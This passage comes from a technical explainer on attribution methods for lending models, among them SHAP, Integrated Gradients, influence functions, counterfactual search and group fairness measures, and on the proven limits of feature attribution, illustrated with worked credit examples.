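where C(d,|S|) is the number of sets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, which forces the linear model to match the baseline and the applicant exactly. In the credit example, the two scores must therefore add up to 6. The remaining two sets have outputs of 2 and 1 and equal weights. That leaves 3 points over, and the best fit shares them equally, giving 3.5 and 2.5 again.

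Very small and nearly complete sets get the most weight in the fit because they isolate the effect of a single feature most clearly. With 23 features, for example, a set of one has 352,716 times the weight of a set of 11. KernelSHAP saves time by fitting the line to a sample of the sets instead of all of them, and each run of the model helps to estimate every score. Because of this sampling, the scores are estimates and can change slightly between calculations.

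TreeSHAP works only for models made of decision trees, such as LightGBM, but it doesn't need to sample. A tree sends each case down one branch after another to a leaf, which holds a number. Whether a case reaches a given leaf depends only on the features tested along the way, and a tree five levels deep tests at most five. TreeSHAP therefore goes through each tree and tracks how feature sets of each size reach the leaves, instead of running the model on every set separately. The work grows roughly in proportion to T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves in each and D their depth. For 1,000 trees with 32 leaves and a depth of 5, that is 1,000 × 32 × 25 = 800,000 basic steps, compared with more than eight million runs through all 1,000 trees. So a lender that uses boosted trees can't reasonably say that SHAP scores take too much computation.

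### Integrated Gradients

Deep networks usually have too many inputs for exact Shapley values, but their gradients are cheap. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed adding up gradients along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the case x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

In the credit example, the line runs through the points (t,t) as t goes from 0 to 1. The scores are

- for a: ∫₀¹ (2 + 6t²) dt = 2 + 2 = 4
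- for b: ∫₀¹ (1 + 3t²) dt = 1 + 1 = 2

The scores add up to 6 because adding up a function's rate of change along a path gives its total change. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. Using the whole path also solves the problem of the flat function, since the line from 0 to 2 includes the stretch where the output rises.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients divide the joint term differently. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, explain that Integrated Gradients splits a product according to its exponents. The term 3a²b is 3 × a × a × b, so a supplies two of the three feature factors and gets 2 of the 3 points. SHAP splits the points equally because the term is zero if either feature is missing. If the exponent of a were 100, Integrated Gradients would give a about 99% of the term, while SHAP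 would still give it half. The equal split makes sense if the question is what each feature contributes by being present at all, though Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find it naive.

The two methods can also be pictured as routes across a square. Raising a from 0 to 1 before changing b gives scores of (2,4), and raising b first gives (5,1). SHAP averages the scores from these two routes along the edges, while Integrated Gradients follows the diagonal. Sundararajan and Najmi show that the methods converge if each feature's change is divided into many small steps and every step counts as a separate player.

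Their example of a cubed sum shows an advantage of the diagonal path. Suppose an applicant owes $5,000 on one card and $1,000 on another, and a model's risk score is the cube of the total debt in thousands of dollars, or 216. Integrated Gradients assigns 180 to the first card and 36 to the second, the same ratio as the debts. SHAP assigns them 170 and 46, so it attributes more of the score to each dollar on the smaller card than to each dollar on the larger one, which is hard to justify when the model uses only the total.

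Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that Integrated Gradients was the only method based on a single path that treats symmetric features alike, but later researchers found counterexamples. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repaired the result by requiring scores to stay the same when a feature's units change, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and by excluding paths that double back. They also proved that several other sets of axioms each uniquely determine the method. SHAP has its own uniqueness theorem, so the choice between the two methods depends on which axioms one adopts.

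Software replaces the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 points to get within 5% of the integral. In the credit example, 20 equal steps, with the gradient taken at the end of each, give scores of 4.15 and 2.08. These add up to 6.23 instead of 6, an error of about 4%. With 100 steps, the total is 6.05. Because the correct total is known, anyone can check whether the software used enough steps.

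Integrated Gradients also helped Sundararajan and colleagues find a design flaw in a network that predicted the activity of molecules, after the method unexpectedly gave identical scores to atoms with different neighbours. The method doesn't work for decision trees because their output changes in jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. A lender with boosted trees would use TreeSHAP instead.

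### Choosing a baseline

We can also compare the same applicant with someone who is also one month behind but has an empty card. The baseline is then (1,0), which scores 2, leaving 4 points to explain. SHAP gives (0,4) because the two people have the same arrears and differ only in card use. Occlusion and Integrated Gradients give the same result, while the gradient stays at (8,4) because it doesn't use a baseline.

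The zero means that arrears don't explain why this applicant scored higher than the baseline person, though the model may still use arrears. A lender could therefore remove a feature from an explanation by choosing a baseline that has the same value for that feature as the applicant.

Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that a refused borrower may find a baseline more useful if it matches them on anything they can't change, such as age. This could help them work out what to change to get approved, but it could also hide grounds for contesting the decision, because age would score zero even if the model penalised older applicants heavily.

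Setting every feature to zero often doesn't give a neutral baseline. Chen and colleagues describe a linear model that gives men lower predictions than women. If the data record men as 0, the zero baseline is male, and a man's sex gets a score of 0. If they record men as 1, the baseline is female, and the same man's sex gets a score of −10, although the model and its prediction are the same. Using the average person as the baseline avoids this, but that person is part man and part woman. For images, a common baseline is a black picture, so a black pixel can never receive any credit.

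The usual solution is to use many real people as baselines and average the scores. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that this gives the same result as one Shapley calculation in which each absent feature takes its values from those people. If half of the comparison group is at (0,0) and half at (1,0), the credit example gives the average of (3.5,2.5) and (0,4), or (1.75,3.25). These scores add up to 5, which is the applicant's score of 6 minus the group's average of 1. The lender still has to choose whom to include in the group.

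### When features are correlated

Drawing absent features from a population raises another question. If an analyst knows that the applicant is one month behind, should the missing card use come from everybody or only from people who are also one month behind? SHAP has a version for each answer:

- marginal: v(S) = the average of f with the features in S fixed at the applicant's values and the others drawn from the whole population
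- conditional: v(S) = the average of f over people who share the applicant's values for the features in S

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP using conditional expectations. These are hard to compute, so they approximated them by treating the features as independent, which gives marginal expectations. The two are equal if the features are independent.

Suppose the two features are perfectly correlated, with half of the population at (0,0) and half at (1,1). The average output is 3, which leaves 3 points to explain. The marginal scores are the average of (3.5,2.5) and (0,0), or (1.75,1.25). The conditional scores are (1.5,1.5), because learning either feature reveals the other and immediately raises the expected output from 3 to 6.

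A simpler model, 6a, gives everyone in this population the same score as before but doesn't use b. The marginal scores become (3,0), while the conditional scores stay at (1.5,1.5), so b gets half the credit even though the model doesn't use it. Shapley's dummy axiom still holds, because it applies to v rather than to the model. Knowing b changes the expected output, so b isn't a dummy in the conditional version of v.

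The same thing happens with real data. Chen and colleagues describe a mortality risk model that didn't use body mass index. Conditional SHAP still gave the index a high score because it was correlated with features the model did use, including arm circumference and blood pressure.

The choice between marginal and conditional SHAP matters when an analyst is looking for discrimination. A lending model might use postcode but not ethnicity, in a city where the two are closely linked. Marginal SHAP gives ethnicity a score of zero because the model's formula doesn't include it, but the model may still treat ethnic groups differently. Conditional SHAP gives ethnicity a positive or negative score, which can alert an auditor to a proxy. But as Sundararajan and Najmi warn, it can also lead people to believe that the model uses ethnicity directly. A lender that wanted to look fair could publish only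 the marginal scores.

Marginal SHAP has a different weakness. To compute its scores in the example above, it runs the model on (1,0) and (0,1), which match nobody in the population. The model was trained on no such people, so its output for them may be meaningless. With real features, the method can run a model on a 20-year-old who has had a mortgage for 30 years. Some statisticians therefore prefer the conditional version, and *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) cites an argument that only this version is consistent with the standard axioms of probability.

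But conditional scores are much harder to estimate, because few people in any dataset share an applicant's exact income, let alone their exact debts and age as well. If nobody else shares even one of the applicant's values, knowing any single feature identifies the applicant, and every feature gets the same score whatever the model does. Sundararajan and Najmi saw this in data on 442 diabetes patients. Their linear model used three of ten features, but the conditional method also credited the other seven. After they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, it gave all ten the same score.

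Analysts can work around this problem by averaging over similar people instead of identical ones, by assuming that the features follow a normal distribution, or by training a second model to estimate the missing averages. Chen and colleagues think a second model is the most promising approach, but note that its accuracy is hard to check because the true averages are unknown. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) estimates the averages with pretrained networks of the same general type as Kumo-Tabular, so the explanation of one opaque model depends on the accuracy of another.

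The marginal version is usually the better starting point for a lender checking its own model, because it is easier to compute and separates the features the model uses from those merely correlated with them. The conditional version is better for finding out which facts about a person help predict their score. TreeSHAP can compute either version. The marginal form uses a set of baselines, and the conditional form approximates the conditional averages from the number of training cases that went down each branch. Two analysts could therefore run TreeSHAP on the same refusal and get different scores without either making a mistake. To interpret the homeowner's scores, a reader needs to know which version the lender used and whom it compared the homeowner with.

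## Analyses of training data, group differences and counterfactual cases

Feature scores describe how a trained model treats one applicant. Other analyses are needed to assess whether the model was trained on good records, what the applicant could change to get approved, and whether the lender refuses one group more often than another. Several of these analyses need no access to the model's inner workings.

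| Analysis | What the analyst needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Checks of the target, labels and features | Training records, and someone who knows how staff collected them | Staff time |
| Retraining without some records | Training records and training code | One training run per record or group removed |
| Influence functions and gradient tracing | Training records, the model's weights and derivatives, sometimes saved copies from training | From seconds to many hours of computing |
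| Counterfactual search | The ability to run the model on altered cases | Usually seconds per applicant |
| Comparison of groups | Decisions, group membership and later outcomes | Little computing, but a long wait for outcomes |

### Checking the data

The homeowner's lender wants to avoid losing money, but its model predicts whether a borrower will fall 90 days behind. A borrower who falls behind and later pays with interest may cost the lender nothing. To find out whether arrears are a good proxy for losses, the lender can compare its actual losses on past borrowers who had the same risk score. If it lost an average of $200 on young borrowers and $900 on older borrowers with that score, the model overstates the risk of lending to the young compared with the old.

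Labels, the recorded outcomes a model learns from, can also be biased. Police records show arrests rather than crimes, so they partly measure where officers patrol. A lender's staff might give some customers an extra month before recording a missed payment. An analyst could ask two people to relabel a few hundred files without knowing whose they are, then check whether the new labels differ from the originals more often for one group than for another.

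Sometimes a feature leaks the outcome that the model is meant to predict. A lending dataset might include the number of calls from the collections department, which only starts calling after a borrower misses payments. A model trained on it would be very accurate on old records and fail on new applicants, who have had no calls. The lender can prevent this by finding out when staff recorded each feature and dropping any recorded after the lending decision. It can also train a model on each feature alone, because a single feature that predicts default almost perfectly is suspicious.

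People missing from the training data are harder to notice. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, deliberately created such a gap. They trained a logistic regression on the records of 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. They deleted 20 of the 21 who had not, and the resulting model misclassified many children in the test data. The cause was hard to see from the model's weights, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the one marking a patient as a child. But when Koh and Liang estimated how much each training record had affected the prediction for one misclassified child, the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient.

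Counting people by age would have revealed the gap much faster, but nobody thought to count the children. Influence estimates are most useful when investigators don't know which group to count.

### Estimating the influence of a training record

The most direct way to measure a past borrower's influence on a model's predictions is to delete that borrower's record, retrain the model and compare the predictions. If a logistic regression takes one second to train on the 10,459 FICO records, repeating this for every record takes about three hours and gives results for every applicant. A network that takes a day to train would need almost 29 years.

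Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Write L(z,θ) for the loss, or error, on record z when the model's adjustable numbers are θ. Training finds the θ̂ that minimises the average loss over n records. Koh and Liang consider what would happen if z counted slightly more in that average. The loss on a new case would change at the rate

I(z,new) = −∇L(new,θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z,θ̂)

∇L(z,θ̂) is z's pull on the model's parameters. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, and it measures how firmly all the records together hold the parameters in place. Multiplying the pull by H⁻¹ shows how far the parameters move, and ∇L(new,θ̂) converts that movement into a change in the loss on the new case. Deleting z reduces its weight by 1/n, so the estimated effect of deletion is −I(z,new)/n. The loss for the refused homeowner can't be calculated because nobody knows yet whether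 the homeowner would have repaid, but the gradient of the homeowner's score can replace ∇L(new,θ̂).

Suppose, as a simple example, that a lender assigns everyone the same risk, θ, chosen to minimise the average of ½(y − θ)², where y is 1 for a default and 0 for repayment. If 20 of 100 borrowers defaulted, θ̂ is 0.20. The gradient for a defaulter is 0.20 − 1 = −0.8 and H is 1, so deleting one defaulter should change θ̂ by −0.8/100, to 0.192. Retraining without that borrower gives 19/99, which also rounds to 0.192.

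The estimate is less accurate when many records are removed at once. For ten defaulters it gives 0.120, while retraining gives 10/90, or 0.111. For all 20 it gives 0.040, while retraining gives 0. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) adds a correction for groups, which brought the estimates closer to the retraining results in linear models.

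The formula assumes that training reached the lowest point of a smooth, bowl-shaped loss. Logistic regression can meet this condition, and when Koh and Liang tested the formula on a logistic regression that recognised handwritten digits, its estimates closely matched the results of retraining. Neural networks generally don't meet it, though on a tiny network with 2,616 weights the estimates still had a correlation of 0.86 with the retraining results. For a network with a million weights, H has a trillion entries, so Koh and Liang compute only its effect on one gradient at a time instead of writing it out. Boosted trees need their own versions of the method, such as those in *Finding Influential Training Samples for Gradient Boosted Decision Trees* (2018).

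A training record can strongly influence a prediction without resembling the new case. Koh and Liang used a network to tell dogs from fish, and some of the training pictures that most helped it classify a particular fish correctly were of dogs.

TracIn, a method from Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, follows the training process instead. Each training step adjusts the model's numbers slightly to reduce the loss on one record or a small batch, and this also changes the loss on the new case. TracIn estimates the total reduction from all the steps that used z:

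TracIn(z,new) = Σ η ∇L(new,w) · ∇L(z,w)

where w stands for the model's numbers at each step and η for the step size. In the one-number model, a step of size 0.1 on a defaulter's record moves θ from 0.20 to 0.28. The formula predicts that the loss for another defaulter will fall by 0.1 × (−0.8) × (−0.8) = 0.064, and it actually falls by 0.061. For a borrower who repays, the loss rises.

Developers rarely store every training step, so the practical version of TracIn uses a few saved copies of the model, called checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that this may make the estimates less accurate. The results also depend on which checkpoints are used. When Garima and colleagues looked for mislabelled pictures, an early checkpoint turned up more deer and frogs, while a later one turned up more trucks. A lender that kept only its final model would have lost some of this kind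 of information.

TracIn and influence functions can score duplicate records differently. If a file contains two copies of one borrower's record, deleting one may change the model little, so influence functions give both copies low scores even if deleting both would change it a lot. TracIn scores each copy by the training steps that used it.

TracIn is good at finding isolated labelling mistakes, because a mislabelled record has a large influence on its own prediction. Garima and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 5,000 of 50,000 pictures and ranked the whole set by this self-influence. The 10,000 highest-ranked pictures included more than 4,000 of the mistakes, while 10,000 chosen at random would include about 1,000. But if a lender's staff had mislabelled every borrower from one district in the same way, those records would reinforce one another's wrong labels and might not stand out.

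Quick estimates of how deleting training data would change a model's output often fail on larger networks. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) deleted random 1% portions of the training data, retrained the model each time and compared the real changes with the predicted ones. They used rank correlation, which is 1 if the predictions put the changes in the right order and about 0 if they are guesses. On an image network, two leading older methods scored only about 0.25, while MAGIC, which differentiates through every step of the training run, scored 0.96. On a language model with two billion parameters, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the older methods did no better than guessing.

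MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and it has to start again for each new prediction. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) tried to explain 500 predictions with fewer than 500 calculations. With one calculation per prediction, the correlation was 0.91 for an image network and above 0.99 for a small language model, but with only 50 calculations, their best method reached correlations of just 0.34 and 0.39. A lender with a neural network could therefore get an accurate answer for one disputed refusal, but probably not for every applicant.

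Methods that trace gradients often assume a simpler training algorithm than the one developers used. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) adapted one such method to AdamW, the usual training algorithm for modern networks. On GPT-2, an early language model, this raised the rank correlation from 0.37 to 0.73 in one test. On a small image network trained with large steps, the adapted method still scored only 0.09.

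Even exact calculations of influence can rank the same training records differently. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic regression on pictures of clothes, a model simple enough to compute the effects accurately. Deleting a record gave a different ranking from increasing its weight, and measuring the model's loss gave a different ranking from measuring its raw score for a category. An analyst therefore has to state exactly what change to the data the influence score describes.

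Because training involves random choices, training a network twice on the same data can produce two different models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates how a record affects the whole range of models that training might produce, while MAGIC holds the random choices fixed and explains one particular model. A refused applicant would usually want to know about the model used to refuse them, but a lender deciding whether to buy more data would care about the whole range.

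### Searching for a counterfactual

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, treat a counterfactual explanation as the result of a search. They keep the model fixed and look for the altered application x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x,x′)

where x is the real application, y′ is the output the applicant wants, and d measures the distance between the two applications. The search increases λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′, and the distance term keeps the changes small.

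If a lender using the earlier credit model, f(a,b) = 2a + b + 3a²b, approves scores of 2 or less, an applicant who is one month behind with a full card is rejected with a score of 6. Clearing the card would lower the score to 2, and so would reducing the arrears to a third of a month with the card still full. If the lender measures arrears in months, reducing them is the "nearest" change, since arrears change by 0.67 while clearing the card changes card use by 1. In days, the same reduction is a change of 20, so clearing the card is nearest.

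*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) identifies this lack of a common scale as a key difficulty. Wachter and colleagues suggest removing the units by dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is a customer's typical distance from the median. But if most customers have no arrears, this deviation is zero and the formula divides by zero. The lender still has to decide how hard it is to clear 20 days of arrears compared with a card balance.

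Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a small network that predicted first-year law-school grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance-test score. With a plain distance measure, the search produced an impossible grade average of 8.4 for one student. With the scaled distance, it found that one Black student's predicted grade would be average if the student had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the test and were white. The student could not use this result as advice, but it is good evidence for contesting the prediction.

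A lender that holds race or age fixed when searching for counterfactual cases, to give practical advice, should also run the search with every feature free to change.

Other advice fails for less obvious reasons. If an applicant has to wait a year for an old missed payment to matter less, the lender may have replaced its model by then. Changing one feature can also change another. For example, someone who takes a better-paid job resets their time in current employment to zero. Wachter and colleagues deliberately ignore such links, partly because counterfactuals can help people find mistakes in their files, and a mistake in one entry needn't affect the others. This is sensible for checking a file, but advice about what to do has to allow for side effects.

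NICE (Brughmans, Leyman and Martens, 2021) finds a similar past applicant who received the other decision and copies that person's values into the application, one feature at a time, until the decision changes. Each round tries every remaining feature, so the homeowner's 23 features require at most 276 runs of the model. The method works with any classifier, including boosted trees. In tests on 40 datasets, the most plausible counterfactuals required larger changes or changes to more features.

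*Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations* (Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) notes that existing methods often miss the nearest counterfactual or find none for some people. The paper's method is guaranteed to find the nearest one for every applicant, even when the model is a neural network.

### Comparing groups

An outside analyst can look for disparate impact without running the model, provided the lender supplies its decisions, scores and outcomes. Common measures include:

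- Selection-rate ratio: the approval rate in one group divided by the rate in the group that does best.
- True-positive rate: the share of people who would repay whom the lender approves. Many analysts want it to be equal across groups.
- Calibration: among people with a 20% risk score, 20% default, and likewise for every other score, in each group separately.

Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, and 50 in each would repay.

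| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved | 45 of 50 | 36 of 50 |
| Defaulters approved | 15 of 50 | 6 of 50 |
| Approval rate | 60% | 42% |
| True-positive rate | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Default among the approved | 25% | 14% |
| Correct decisions | 80% | 80% |

The selection ratio is 42/60 = 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from American employment law, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign. A difference in repayment rates can't explain this ratio, because half of each group would repay. The true-positive rates show that the lender turns away 14 good borrowers in group B and 5 in group A. Approved members of group B also default less often, which suggests that they had to look safer to get a loan. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal these differences, because the lender is right about 80 people in each group.

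None of these numbers can settle whether the lender holds group B to a stricter standard. Two very different sets of scores and rules produce exactly the same totals:

| | Risk scores in group A | Risk scores in group B | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff | 60 people at 25%, 40 at 87.5% | 42 people at 14%, 58 at 76% | Approve anyone below 60% |
| Two cutoffs | 42 people at 14%, 18 at 50%, 40 at 87.5% | The same as group A | Approve below 60% in group A, below 40% in group B |

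The scores are calibrated in both cases. With two cutoffs, the lender refuses 18 people in group B whom it would have approved had they been in group A. Approving them would make all the rates equal, and nine of the 18 would repay.

With one cutoff, everyone faces the same rule, but the model gives a high risk score to more of group B's borrowers who would repay. To raise group B's true-positive rate to 0.90, the lender would have to approve nine more borrowers who would repay. Only 14 of the 58 people with a 76% risk score would repay, and the lender can't tell which ones from their scores, so it would need to approve about 37 of the 58, and about 28 of those would default. Better features might avoid these extra defaults. The lender can check its own cutoffs to find out which case applies, but an outsider who sees only approvals and defaults can't. Even with the scores, none of these measures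 shows why the groups' scores differ or who should pay for a remedy.

The lender wouldn't normally know the true-positive rates either, unless it had lent to a sample of the people its model rejected.

A hundred applicants per group is also a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for the selection ratio runs from 0.53 to 0.93, so the true ratio could be above 0.80, and the difference in default rates could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 applicants per group and the same rates, the interval would be 0.68 to 0.72. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) shows that fixed thresholds often raise false alarms in small groups, such as those defined by race, sex and age together, and miss real differences in large ones. Ferrara recommends statistical tests that account for group size, and some groups turn out to be too small for any conclusion.

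When groups repay at different rates, a lender can't give them all the same approval rate, true-positive rate and default rate among the approved, unless it approves nobody who would repay. Suppose 50 of 100 people in group A would repay, but only 40 of 100 in group B. If the lender approves 50 people from each group with a true-positive rate of 0.90, it approves 45 who would repay in group A and 36 in group B, so the default rates among the approved are 10% and 28%.

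Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score for defaulters in both groups, and the same average score for repayers in both groups. A model's scores can meet all three only if the groups have equal default rates or the model predicts perfectly.

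The proof is short. If a share p of a group defaults, calibrated scores average p across the group. Write D for the average score of defaulters and R for that of repayers:

p = pD + (1 − p)R, which gives p(1 − D) = (1 − p)R

If D and R are the same in both groups, this equation allows only one value of p, unless prediction is perfect (D = 1 and R = 0). The result applies to human judges as well as models. The conflict arose over COMPAS, whose critics pointed to unequal error rates while its defenders pointed to calibration.

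The two groups of applicants, 200 people in all, have equal default rates, so the theorem doesn't make the gaps in that example unavoidable. Repayers have almost the same average score in both groups, 31% in group A and 32% in group B, but with one cutoff their true-positive rates differ by 18 percentage points. This can happen because the theorem concerns average scores, and true-positive rates also depend on where the lender puts its cutoff.

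*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) uses this difference between scores and decisions to ease the conflict. It keeps the scores calibrated and separately equalises the decisions' error rates, which worked on the COMPAS data. A lender that did this with a different cutoff for each group would treat some people from different groups differently despite their having the same score, so it would still have to choose between two ideas of fairness.

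**Hidden differences in treatment.** Equal approval rates can hide unequal treatment if a model favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so that the effects cancel out. Ferrara tests for this by training a second model to predict each person's group from their SHAP scores. If the second model does better than chance, the first treats the groups differently. The reason could be acceptable, such as a difference in income, so the result calls for further investigation. Another of Ferrara's tests checks whether a ranking still depends on group membership after allowing for relevant features. It needs only the inputs, the groups and the ranking.

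Leaving sensitive features out of a model doesn't guarantee equal results. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, trained models without them on 20,000 applications to a lender in southern Europe. A logistic regression had a selection ratio of 0.67 for a disadvantaged group, whose true-positive rate was 16.5 percentage points lower. A neural network correctly told a defaulter from a repayer in 79% of pairs, compared with 73% for the logistic regression, but its selection ratio was only 0.58. Reweighting the training records raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered the share of pairs judged correctly by about one percentage point.

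## What has been proved about the limits of attribution

A borrower who is refused a loan and given SHAP scores will probably use them to guess how the model would treat a slightly different application. If card balances have a high positive score, paying off a card seems likely to help. Mathematicians have proved that such guesses can be wrong even when every score is exact. The proofs concern what someone can learn from the scores alone, so they matter more to the borrower than to the lender, which can check a guess by running the model again.

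### A score of zero for the deciding feature

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A decision tree has two yes-or-no features and these outputs:

| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | −1/2 | 3/2 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the output is a risk score in points, x₁ = 1 means the applicant has a guarantor, and x₂ = 1 means the applicant is under 30. Everyone with a guarantor scores 1, whatever their age, so an applicant under 30 with a guarantor, (1,1), scores 1 because of the guarantor alone.

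If all four kinds of applicant are equally common, the average output is 3/4 when nothing is known, 1 given the guarantor, 5/4 given the applicant's age, and 1 given both. Averaging over the two orders of adding the features gives these SHAP scores:

- for x₁: [(1 − 3/4) + (1 − 5/4)] / 2 = 0
- for x₂: [(5/4 − 3/4) + (1 − 1)] / 2 = 1/4

The guarantor raises the expected output by 1/4 when added first and lowers it by 1/4 when added second, so the two effects cancel. An applicant who saw these scores might conclude that the lender had ignored the guarantor and penalised them for being young, even though age made no difference to the result.

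The misleading ranking doesn't depend on the carefully chosen numbers needed for an exact zero. If the tree returns p instead of 3/2 at (0,1), the other feature's score becomes (4.5 − 3p)/8 and age's becomes (p + 0.5)/8. Age's score is then larger in absolute value for any p between 1 and 2.5.

The problem also occurs in models other than trees and with features that aren't yes-or-no. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, describe a model with the same fault whose output is Lipschitz-continuous, meaning there is a limit on how steeply it can rise or fall. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that a feature with no bearing on a prediction can have the largest score.

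### Logic-based explanations and corrected scores

Létoffé and colleagues prefer logic-based explanations, which give the conditions that guarantee an output. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose values fix the output whatever values the other features take. A contrastive explanation is a set of features that could change the output if their values varied while the others stayed the same. Neither kind includes unnecessary features. For the applicant with a guarantor, x₁ is the only explanation of either kind. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it appears in at least one abductive explanation, so age is irrelevant here.

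Their corrected SHAP scores keep Shapley's formula but change the payoff. Instead of the average output, v(S) is 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the output and 0 if it doesn't. In the example, v is 1 for {x₁} and for {x₁, x₂}, and 0 for {x₂} and the empty set:

- for x₁: [(1 − 0) + (1 − 0)] / 2 = 1
- for x₂: [(0 − 0) + (1 − 1)] / 2 = 0

In general, irrelevant features get a score of zero and relevant ones get a positive score. For the applicant with both a bankruptcy and a court judgment, the corrected method gives each a score of 1/2, whereas occlusion gave each zero.

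But the same researchers acknowledge that an all-or-nothing payoff loses detail. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva, 2025) describes a model with three features and a case where changing any one feature leaves the output the same. Changing the first and second features together can alter the output in one way, the first and third in four ways, and the second and third in two. Fixing any two features guarantees the output, so the corrected scores are 1/3 each. The paper also proposes a finer version that credits each feature with the alterations that fixing it would prevent, which gives shares of 36%, 21% and 43%.

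Corrected scores can also take far more computation. Calculating them is NP-hard even for some kinds of model whose ordinary SHAP scores are easy to compute. A tool called nuSHAP saves time by checking the guarantee on a sample of cases instead of every possible case, but this weakens the guarantee. If the sample is the training data and nobody else in it has the applicant's exact income, income alone will appear to guarantee the output, even if the model ignores income.

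### What it means for a feature not to matter

A defender of SHAP can reply that it measures how each fact moves the expected output away from the population's average, while the corrected scores measure which facts guarantee the result. For someone who doesn't yet know about the guarantor, learning that the applicant is under 30 raises the expected score from 0.75 to 1.25, and age's score of 1/4 is half of that rise. *The Struggles of Feature-Based Explanations* (2020) makes this argument about Shapley methods and methods that look for minimal sufficient sets of features. Each kind has its own correct answer, and sometimes neither answer clearly shows how the model reached its prediction.

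Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, extend the idea to other methods. Null importance is a precise statement of what it would mean for a feature not to matter, and there are several versions:

| Sense | The feature does not matter if |
|---|---|
| Functional, whole model | Changing it never changes the model's output for anyone |
| Functional, one case | Changing it slightly doesn't change the output for this case |
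| Statistical, alone | It carries no information about the real outcome |
| Statistical, given the rest | It adds no information to the other features |
| Risk-based | The best possible model without it predicts equally well |
| Causal | Intervening to change it would not change the real outcome |

In the guarantor example, age matters to the model as a whole, because it changes the score of anyone without a guarantor, but not for this applicant. Fairness criteria differ in the same way. A lender that leaves ethnicity out of its model makes ethnicity functionally irrelevant, but equal approval rates across ethnic groups require the decisions to be statistically independent of ethnicity. Raskutti and colleagues don't think any one definition is correct for every purpose.

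They also advise against comparing methods that target different senses as if they had the same target. That makes it hard to interpret a test in which Létoffé and colleagues compared the features that SHAP and nuSHAP ranked highest on 11 datasets. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the average overlap ranged from 0.84 for iris flowers to 0.00 for handwritten digits, with 0.37 for a census table. The paper describes this as essentially no correlation, which is too strong for the smallest tables. Even a low overlap can't show that SHAP is wrong, since two methods that measure different things should give different rankings.

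The reply shows that SHAP makes no mathematical error, but people who use the scores still have to explain what they measure. A lender would mislead the applicant by sending scores of 0 and 1/4 without that explanation.

### Predicting the effect of a small change

The refused homeowner may simply want to know whether raising or lowering a feature a little would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that many attribution methods can't reliably answer this. Their theorem covers every method with two properties:

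- Completeness: the scores add up to the model's output for the case minus its average output over the baseline.
- Linearity: if the model just adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score is the one it would get if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. (Shapley's axiom of the same name is about adding payoffs, not features.)

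A model with only one feature is enough to show the problem, because completeness then determines the score: it is the output for the case minus the average output. Suppose the feature is the share of a card limit in use, the applicant has used half, and the comparison group is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Three models all give this applicant an output of 0.5:

| Model | Slope up to 0.6 | Slope above 0.6 | Average output | Applicant's score |
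|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +6 | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| B | −1 | +4 | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| C | +1 | −4 | 0.1 | +0.4 |

If the applicant uses slightly more of the card's limit, model A's output rises and model B's falls, yet the applicant's score is −0.4 in both. Models A and C are identical up to 0.6, yet their scores have opposite signs. The scores depend on each model's outputs for people who use much more of their limit than this applicant does, so they don't help predict the effect of a small change.

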